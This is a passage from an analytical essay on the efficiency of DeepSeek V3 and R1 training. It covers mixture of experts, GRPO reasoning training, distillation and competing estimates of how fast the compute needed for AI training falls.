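Each GPU can receive about 50 GB a second from other machines, so 2,048 GPUs would need a little over 11 days to receive the data. They then have to send the results back, and both transfers happen again in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI concluded that communication alone could easily take longer than the 55 days the whole run took.

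This estimate is pessimistic because it puts all the traffic on the slow links between machines. It also assumes 16-bit numbers in both directions, but DeepSeek sent the outward vectors in 8 bits. If we correct for the 8-bit vectors and assume the backward pass carries as much traffic as the forward pass, the total is about 34 days, still well over half the run.

One remedy was to limit the router to experts on at most four machines for each token. The system sends one copy of the token to each machine, and links inside the machine, which are about four times as fast as those between machines, pass it on to the right chips. This cuts the worst case to about 17 days.

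DeepSeek also used a schedule called DualPipe. DeepSeek found that computation and communication took about equal time, so chips that did one after the other would be idle for half the run. DualPipe runs a forward pass and a backward pass side by side on different pieces of text, staggered so that a chip calculates for one while the network carries data for the other. At best this halves the time. It uses 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle the traffic, and each chip has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. Wang and Kantarcioglu point to later work showing that the two-way arrangement behind the second copy was unnecessary. In the timings of Zhao and colleagues, chips were still idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step.

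Even with these optimizations, DeepSeek's chips did only slightly more arithmetic per second than Meta's. By Zhao and colleagues' counts of arithmetic per token, which include attention, V3's chips averaged about $3.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. Those for Llama 3 405B averaged about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$, assuming Meta used about 15 trillion tokens. Meta trained a dense model in 16-bit arithmetic on H100s, which have faster links than DeepSeek's H800s. The 8-bit arithmetic and the scheduling therefore largely made up for DeepSeek's slower links and the traffic that experts create, making the mixture of experts practical on H800s.

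### Where the methods came from

| Method | Origin | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Others, by 2017; DeepSeek added smaller experts and a shared one in January 2024 | Perhaps 7 times less compute |
| Load balancing by bias | DeepSeek, 2024, a few months before V3 | Small gain in quality |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, with V2 in May 2024 | Unmeasured; the main saving is in running the model |
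| Multi-token prediction | Researchers at Meta, 2024; DeepSeek changed the design | Better at programming, almost no change in loss |
| 8-bit training | Nvidia and others; the small scaling groups at this size were new in V3 | Up to twice the speed for most multiplications |
| DualPipe | New in V3, building on a 2023 scheduling method | Up to twice the speed |

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 17 innovations in V3's pretraining, 5 of which DeepSeek developed. Even that share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. Mixture of experts, the oldest method listed, saved the most compute. Any laboratory could read about it by 2024, but Meta still trained Llama 3 405B as a dense model. Meta, at least, had considerable room to train more efficiently, and most of the ideas it needed were public.

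The ideas alone were not enough to make V3 cheap to train. A mixture of experts has to spread work evenly across its experts and move data between them, problems a dense model doesn't have. Much of what was new in V3 dealt with those problems, and DeepSeek then published its solutions, along with code for several of them.

### What American laboratories already had

Outsiders have only hints about whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already using these methods. TechTalks' *Under the hood* (2025) notes that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini models reportedly use mixtures of experts. If so, OpenAI had the main saving by March 2023, when it released GPT-4, though perhaps with fewer and larger experts than V3's. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, and Zhao and colleagues say only that no open large model had used it before V3, so a closed one may have. No similar hint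 exists for latent attention, but any laboratory could have adopted it from the V2 paper, which came out seven months before V3.

The methods for reducing traffic between chips were probably less useful to American companies. Nvidia had cut the bandwidth between H800s in the same machine from 900 to 400 GB a second to comply with export rules, and DeepSeek designed V3's training around that limit. A company with H100s has less of a bottleneck to remove.

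Prices are weak evidence of efficiency too. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much per output token for o1 as DeepSeek charged for its competing model, but Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin. Epoch's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American laboratories in software efficiency by about six months. That guess is uncertain because it relies on comparing V3's base model with American models whose training compute is secret, and a laboratory can match a rival's quality by spending more as well as by using better methods. It still deserves some weight because Epoch's researchers had studied V3 closely. If it is right, V3 showed that Meta and other developers of open models could have trained more efficiently, but it revealed little or no such room for improvement at the leading laboratories.

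### What may lie in the data

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the model's architecture in great detail but its training text in only a few paragraphs. It mentions that the text has a larger share of mathematics and programming than V2's, covers more languages and contains less duplication. It doesn't list sources or include an ablation of the data.

The base models' scores give some indication of how much the training text mattered. If the mixture of experts was worth a factor of 7, V3 should be about as good as a dense model of $7 \times 37 \approx 260$ billion parameters. Llama 3 405B is larger and was trained on a similar amount of text, so it should be slightly ahead. It was slightly ahead at plain text prediction, with 0.542 bits per byte to V3's 0.548 (lower is better), and the two tied at about 83% on a trivia test. But V3 solved 61.6% of competition mathematics problems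 to Llama's 49.0%, and 65.2% of the coding problems in HumanEval to Llama's 54.9%.

A more efficient architecture should help fairly evenly across subjects, so a lead concentrated in mathematics and programming looks more like the effect of training text rich in both, with multi-token prediction also helping somewhat with programming. Epoch AI also thought it fairly likely that DeepSeek's data was better than Meta's, but stressed that outsiders know little about it. Some of the text may have come from other companies' models. The estimate of 7 is too uncertain to determine exactly how much of the remaining gain is due to data, especially if the gain from the mixture-of-experts design is larger at V3's scale.

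Better data, like better architecture, counts as algorithmic slack, but it is harder for competitors to copy. Anyone can rebuild V3's router from the published code, but DeepSeek hasn't released the training text or the procedure that selected it.

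## Why was R1's reasoning ability so cheap to add?

R1's reasoning training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. The resulting model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 39.2% for V3. The reasoning training took so little compute partly because the method is simple.

### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek trained the experimental R1-Zero directly from V3's base model. A short template told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but gave no examples of good reasoning. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, each training step went as follows:

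1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Text generation is partly random, so the 16 answers differed.
2. A program gave each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the result was right and 0 if it was wrong, plus a reward for using the required layout.
3. The program compared each reward with the others in its group of 16, which gave the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

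4. Training adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limited the effect of any one update, and a small penalty kept the model close to a recent copy of itself.

If a group has only four answers and one is right, the rewards, ignoring the layout reward, are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$, so a rare success has a strong effect. If three are right, each right answer gets $+0.58$ and the wrong one gets $-1.73$. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

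DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The more common method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well, so GRPO's main advantage is that it is cheaper and easier to set up.

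Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had not rewarded longer answers or the use of these words. But doubling the length limit to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200 did make both answer length and scores jump.

### From R1-Zero to R1

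R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and often ignored instructions about format. DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, mostly cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs (Dev1 in the table). The second stage was reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language (Dev2). DeepSeek then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems that the model had answered correctly (Dev3). The last stage was more reinforcement learning, with some of the rewards coming from networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

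| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
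| AlpacaEval 2.0, general helpfulness (%) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of the gain in mathematics. The later stages mainly made the model pleasant to use and better at programming, and its science score fell slightly. Memorised test questions can't explain all of the mathematics gain, because R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after its release, while V3 solved 22%.

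Software repair improved much less. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking each attempt takes so long.

Some of the cost also moved from training to use. R1 solved 61.8% of a set of 2024 contest problems, writing about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with about 700 tokens. Generating more tokens with GPT-4o wouldn't have closed the gap, since taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME 2024 score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

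### The bottom of a new curve

Amodei saw huge gains from raising spending on reasoning training from $100,000 to $1 million because this training has its own scaling curve and was still near the bottom of it. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, that increase costs an extra $900,000, while the same gain starting from $100 million costs an extra $900 million. Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which, for a short time, several companies could build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American policy research institute RAND, also places this training early on its scaling curve.

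That explains why the run was cheap, but not why so few companies had done it before. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* poses this puzzle. OpenAI had worked for years on the research behind o1, while DeepSeek probably began in earnest only after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. One answer there comes from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who argued that replication is much easier for a team that roughly knows the right direction and which dead ends to avoid. (How much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI is a separate question.)

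Hendrycks gave Monte Carlo tree search as an example of a dead end. This method explores many possible continuations and had worked well in Go. DeepSeek tried it too, but found that text has far too many possible continuations. It also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. The remaining approach was to let the model guess and check the result. Once someone had shown that this was enough, a newcomer could avoid most of the research cost.

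### How much the base model could already do

Another explanation is that pretraining had already produced most of the ability, and the second stage only made the model use it reliably. Some of the best evidence for this comes from attempts to get the same effect with very little training.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with budget forcing, in which a program stops the model from ending its reasoning and inserts the word "Wait". AIME has only 30 problems, so the full gain is nine problems.

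A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics. Only 53.6% of the answers in the sample were correct, and training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain. The model seems to have learned a way of working more than new facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the same experiment, concludes that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. But the worked reasoning came from Google's Gemini, so the seven GPU-hours don't include the compute Google used to train Gemini to reason.

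Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea without a teacher model. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. The trained models were clearly better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

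Lucky guesses could distort such results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They could clearly judge six hard AIME problems that a base model had solved, and five of those had at least one sound solution. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

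Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the training was valuable. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (its pass@256), but someone without the answer key can't tell which attempt is correct. Training that raises the success rate to 80% per try barely changes pass@256, yet it makes the model useful. Because this takes almost no extra training compute, the improvement counts as algorithmic slack whether the ability was latent or new.

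The distinction matters more for how far the method can go, and later results partly contradict Yue and colleagues on this. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. During training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems it had solved before. Chance could explain part of the gain, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries will fail 256 in a row about 60% of the time. A second experiment provides stronger evidence, because training only on problems with no successes in eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

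*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to borderline problems, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model finds a rare correct one. If so, the fault is in current training methods, and better ones could fix it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities by making a model better at the small steps in a long solution. Suppose a proof needs 20 independent steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million tries, which no pass@k test would detect. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The ability to complete the proof is then new in practice, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

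The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a problem is to the limit of what the base model can do. Yue and colleagues ran their main experiments on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more training would change the result. The latent-ability account is probably right about most of R1's gain, since V3's base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems on a single try, but it may not hold for much longer training runs.

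### The small models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage to fine-tune smaller open models, without reinforcement learning. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
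| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model, which can run on a good personal computer, easily beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at competition mathematics. Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, concluded that there "appears to be a large parameter overhang", meaning small networks could hold far more ability than developers had been putting into them.

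However, small models couldn't easily find that ability by themselves. DeepSeek gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the same model trained on R1's outputs. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation therefore seems to give a small model solutions that it would almost never have found itself, but a large model has to find them first.

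The case for a parameter overhang also depends heavily on the benchmark. On graduate-level science, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 16 points below Claude, and the smallest model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The two smallest models started with an advantage in mathematics because DeepSeek built them on Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already specialised for the subject.

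Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that matching these scores without distillation would take several orders of magnitude more pretraining compute on MATH, but only several times more on GPQA. Its author warns that developers may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The overhang is large for mathematics with checkable answers, but looks more like a factor of a few for general knowledge.

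### Unused slack or a new method?

If the ability was mostly latent, it may have been present in models since about 2023, when GPT-4 came out. DeepSeek partly tested this by running R1-Zero's method on older base models.

DeepSeek's first attempts to teach reasoning through reinforcement learning, on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, failed. As the answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve. The method did work on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and on DeepSeek-V2. It also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which scored 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, before o1, so it can't have learned to reason from o1's published outputs.

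Size can't be the whole explanation, because one model with 7 billion parameters failed and another succeeded. The successful one, Qwen2-Math, had much more mathematical training, which would have made its early answers better. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning works much better from a strong base model because the model earns rewards more often at the start. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one success. At a 1% success rate, that chance falls to 15%, and the other 85% of groups provide no training signal.

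The slack was real, but in open models it seems to have existed for months, not years. V2 was available eight months before R1, and the recipe required no discovery made after V2. Most open models of 2023 were probably too weak at mathematics for the method to work. Among all models of that year, GPT-4 is the most likely to have been strong enough. If its base model was, OpenAI had this slack for up to 18 months before it announced o1, but only OpenAI could have tried the method on that model.

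Better pretraining therefore increased what reinforcement learning could achieve, so R1 is a poor example of ability that had long gone unused. Developers were creating new unused ability with each stronger base model, while OpenAI was still working out how to use it.

### The price of going further

Amodei expected the cheap phase to end quickly. In January 2025, he wrote that companies were working to raise spending on the second stage of training to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. R1's second stage cost under $300,000 in GPU time, so $300 million would be about a thousand times as much.

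Copying a stronger model's outputs doesn't remove this cost. By April 2026, Epoch AI was arguing that building reasoning ability across many kinds of tasks typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Companies with little compute would probably still have to do that training themselves and build the environments for it, which consist of simulated tasks and programs that check the results. DeepSeek had largely left software repair out of R1's training because checking a repair may require running a whole test suite, which takes much longer than checking a mathematics answer.

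## Was DeepSeek ahead of the usual fall in training costs?

V3 was cheap to train compared with the American models it rivalled, but those models were older. Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, so other companies would have achieved part of V3's saving by late 2024 anyway. In January 2025, Amodei argued that they would have achieved all of it.

### Amodei's calculation

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, in four steps:

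1. The cost of reaching a given capability falls about 4x a year. This was a guess. A 2020 paper by his team had put the gain from better algorithms at 1.68x a year, and he thought progress had sped up since.
2. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should now cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by about 2x on the scaling curve. A model only as good as V3 would have cost half as much as Sonnet even with no progress at all.
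4. Multiplying 4 by 2, a model like V3 should cost about 8 times less than the American models of a year before.

Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and V3's final run cost $5.6 million. Amodei concluded that V3 was at best on trend, and probably behind it.

The calculation is slightly unfair to DeepSeek because it counts the time up to January 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and Amodei describes the comparable American models elsewhere in the essay as 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, costs would fall by 2.2x to 3.2x over that period. Doubling this to account for V3's lower quality gives an expected saving of 4.5x to 6.4x instead of 8x. V3 was therefore on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, and ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more.

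| Assumed cost of Sonnet | V3 was cheaper by | After allowing 2x for quality | Months of progress at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20M | 3.6x | 1.8x | 5 |
| $30M | 5.4x | 2.7x | 9 |
| $40M | 7.2x | 3.6x | 11 |
| $50M | 9.0x | 4.5x | 13 |

With 7 to 10 months between the models, V3 was between a few months behind the trend and a few months ahead of it. The result depends just as much on the allowance made for V3 being worse than Sonnet. V3 was ahead of the trend at every price in the table if it was as good as Sonnet, but at or behind the trend at every price if it was 3x behind on the scaling curve. Amodei thought an allowance of 2x was generous to DeepSeek, because Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding.

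Amodei had reasons to want this answer. He runs a competitor, and he wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, which would look less useful if a Chinese company had found a way to do without the chips. He also supplied all three inputs, and outsiders can't check what Sonnet cost. They could check only his comparison of prices. Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. That is a fall of about 6x a year, but prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips.

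### How fast is the trend?

The standard estimate used to come from Ho and colleagues, who found a halving time of 8.4 months. That is 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. Their 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to 1.8x to 6.3x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study.

Even that interval depends on the choice of statistical model. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best gave halving times from 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 256x to 1.6x a year. Their method covers only pretraining, and they warn that it can't reliably measure progress over short periods or the value of a single innovation. It is therefore poorly suited to comparing a model with one released a few months earlier.

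In December 2025, Aaron Scher measured catch-up progress more directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, he found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. He then fitted a line through these models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median fall across scores was 16x a year, and a weighted average was close to 60x.

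A critic suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had made everything after them look efficient. Scher removed both and reran the analysis. The median stayed at 16x and the average fell from 57x to 44x. The critic withdrew the point, but also objected that the results for different scores ranged from about 1.2x to more than 19,000x a year and seemed very sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but pointed out that even the low results were mostly above 3x.

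The two disagreed more about reasoning models, which do better for the same training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. Scher counted this as a real advance in methods, and argued that the running cost is small compared with what a dangerous use of AI would be worth to someone. The critic replied that the running cost matters for most of the work people now pay for. Scher accepted that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress. They disagreed much less about the rate of catch-up than about the method. For the following year, the critic's central forecast implied a fall of about 13x and Scher's a fall of 20x.

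Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability $C$ rises with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability rises with extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$. The estimate of $k$ comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the compute needed fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ each year.

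This estimate is very sensitive to $k$. Using the value from the Llama 2 models gives 4x a year, while using the value from Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full uncertainty range is 1x to 50x. If extra compute adds little capability, as appears to be the case for the Llama 3.1 models, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues also made a direct comparison, much like Scher's, and got a range of 2x to 400x with a median of 10x.

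Epoch AI's 2026 review of these and other estimates gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This is higher than the older figure partly because it includes training after the first stage. The reviewer, who had worked on several of the estimates, called the evidence shoddy. For example, one of his earlier papers had treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time, which a critic calculated could have made progress look as much as nine times too fast.

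| Source | Fall in compute per year | Stated uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x | Text prediction by 231 models, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | about 4x | none | Informal guess about cost |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x to 50x | Combined benchmark scores |
| Scher, December 2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around an overall guess of 20x | Cheapest model to reach each score |
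| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x | Judgement based on several estimates |

The estimates differ enough to matter for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses limits on training compute, gives a range of 3x to 60x a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. If a government banned training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP, then to keep the same capabilities out of reach two years later it would have to lower the limit to about $10^{24}$ FLOP at 3x a year, or $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP at 60x.

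### What do these figures count?

Three of the lower estimates are surprisingly close. Ho and colleagues estimate 3x, Amodei estimates 4x, and Tadepalli cites a study of prices that found a fall of about 3x a year for open models after removing the effect of cheaper chips. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that this agreement is a coincidence because the three figures measure different things.

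The price figure concerns the cost of running models, and Byrnes attributes most of that fall to small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. For the estimate by Ho and colleagues, he relies on the finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) that most of the measured gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

Byrnes objects to Amodei's figure because 4x a year over seven years would be a gain of about 16,000x, which he does not find credible. He credits improvements to the core learning method with less than 10x since 2018, apart from the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak. It buys many more chips, the extra traffic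 between them lowers this to 40%, and its engineers get it back up to 60%. The company might record a 1.5x gain from better methods. But each chip is doing no more arithmetic than before the purchase, so counting this gain as well as the new chips counts the same improvement twice.

Byrnes says he wrote the piece quickly and has never trained a language model, while Amodei has done so for years. Amodei also gave 4x a year as the current rate, so compounding it over seven years overstates his claim. Byrnes replies that any rate close to 4x would still imply an efficiency gain of at least 3,000x over that period. He attributes a gain of 2x or 3x to mixture of experts, well below the roughly 7x that the Ant Group experiments suggest for V3.

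Byrnes also tests his account on nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy. In 2026 it could train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI had spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of 600 in seven years, or about 2.5x a year. Byrnes roughly divides the 600x into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from more efficient use of chips and 8x from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell about 1.9x a year.

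Better data probably also explains much of the gain in the faster estimates. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would make V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Their architectures aren't different enough to account for that. The reviewer thinks better data and gains that grow with scale both played a large part, but isn't sure they account for the full millionfold gain.

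For V3, we can avoid the double counting by comparing FLOP instead of dollars. The comparison then measures only architecture, training methods and data.

### V3 and R1 against particular models

If one model needs less compute than another, and compute requirements fall by a constant factor each year, the saving corresponds to

$$\text{years of progress} = \frac{\ln(\text{compute ratio})}{\ln(\text{annual factor})}$$

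Take V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the Llama model's training compute as $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is 11.5 times V3's $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. At 3x a year, that saving represents

$$\frac{\ln 11.5}{\ln 3} = \frac{2.44}{1.10} \approx 2.2\ \text{years}$$

V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B, so by this measure DeepSeek was almost two years ahead of the trend. If compute requirements fall 10x a year, the saving represents 1.06 years of progress, and V3 was about eight months ahead. Even at 60x a year, it was two months ahead. V3 would be exactly on trend only if requirements fell about 300x a year. V3 was also the better model, so the comparison understates its lead.

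Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also compares V3 with Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024. The Llama model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, only 1.9 times as much as V3's.

The natural comparison for R1 is o1, but OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for R1 and gave a speculative figure of $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the reasoning training.

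| Comparison | Compute ratio | Months between releases | Months of progress at 3x a year | At 4x | At 10x | At 16x | At 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B and V3 | 11.5 | 5 | 27 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B and V3 | 1.9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| o1 (announced September 2024) and R1 | 10 | 4 | 25 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The table shows DeepSeek far ahead of the trend when compared with Meta's largest model or o1, and slightly to well behind it when compared with Llama 3 70B, though none of these comparisons is quite fair.

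The second row is misleading because the formula only works for models of equal quality, and V3 was much better than Llama 3 70B. V3 also beat Llama 3.1 405B, which used six times as much compute as the 70B model. Matching V3 with Meta's methods would therefore have taken more than $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the ratio is again at least 11.5. Meta also trained its smaller models for longer than was efficient, because small models are cheaper to run.

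The first row makes DeepSeek look too good, for the opposite reason. Meta wasn't trying to get the most out of its compute. According to its report, it chose a dense model over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. A laboratory with plenty of chips can reasonably use more compute to lower the risk of a failed run. The five months between releases probably also understate the gap between the two methods, since Llama 3's training text ended at the end of 2023. If Meta had settled its methods by then, about 11 months of progress separated the two, and a fall of about 14x a year would put V3 on trend.

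The same difficulty affects any comparison between two companies. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. OpenAI was more efficient than xAI, but methods didn't improve fivefold that month. Treating the gap as a trend would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million, each year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers can differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach a given capability. V3's 11.5x saving over Meta's model is well within that range.

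The comparison with o1 is more relevant because OpenAI was at the frontier. But most of the compute on both sides went into the base models, and GPT-4o came out in May 2024, seven months before V3, so the saving had longer to accumulate than the four months shown in the table. The compute figure for o1 could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If the true ratio was 3.3 instead of 10, the saving equals about six months of progress at 10x a year, and DeepSeek was roughly on trend. If the ratio was 30, DeepSeek was almost a year ahead.

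The most relevant models for comparison are therefore those whose training compute is secret. Amodei's figures put V3 close to a trend of 4x a year. Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency, which also suggests that V3 was not ahead of the trend. Six months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 4x a year, or about 3 at 10x a year. If Epoch is right, OpenAI or Anthropic could have trained a model like V3 in late 2024 with a third to a half of the compute DeepSeek used.

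V3 was well ahead of other open models, but compared with the leading closed models, it was probably on trend or slightly behind. If training costs fall by closer to 10x a year than 4x, as Epoch AI now thinks, V3 looks even less exceptional than Amodei claimed.

### Catching up and moving ahead

All of these comparisons concern catch-up progress. None shows what would have happened if someone had trained a far larger model with DeepSeek's methods.

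Scher's estimate also measures catch-up. Frontier progress is harder to measure because nobody built the models needed for comparison. To calculate how far improved methods raised the frontier between 2023 and 2025, we would need to know how well a 2025-sized model trained with 2023 methods would have performed. Researchers can only estimate that model's performance by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating, or by fitting an equation like the one from Ho, Denain and colleagues.

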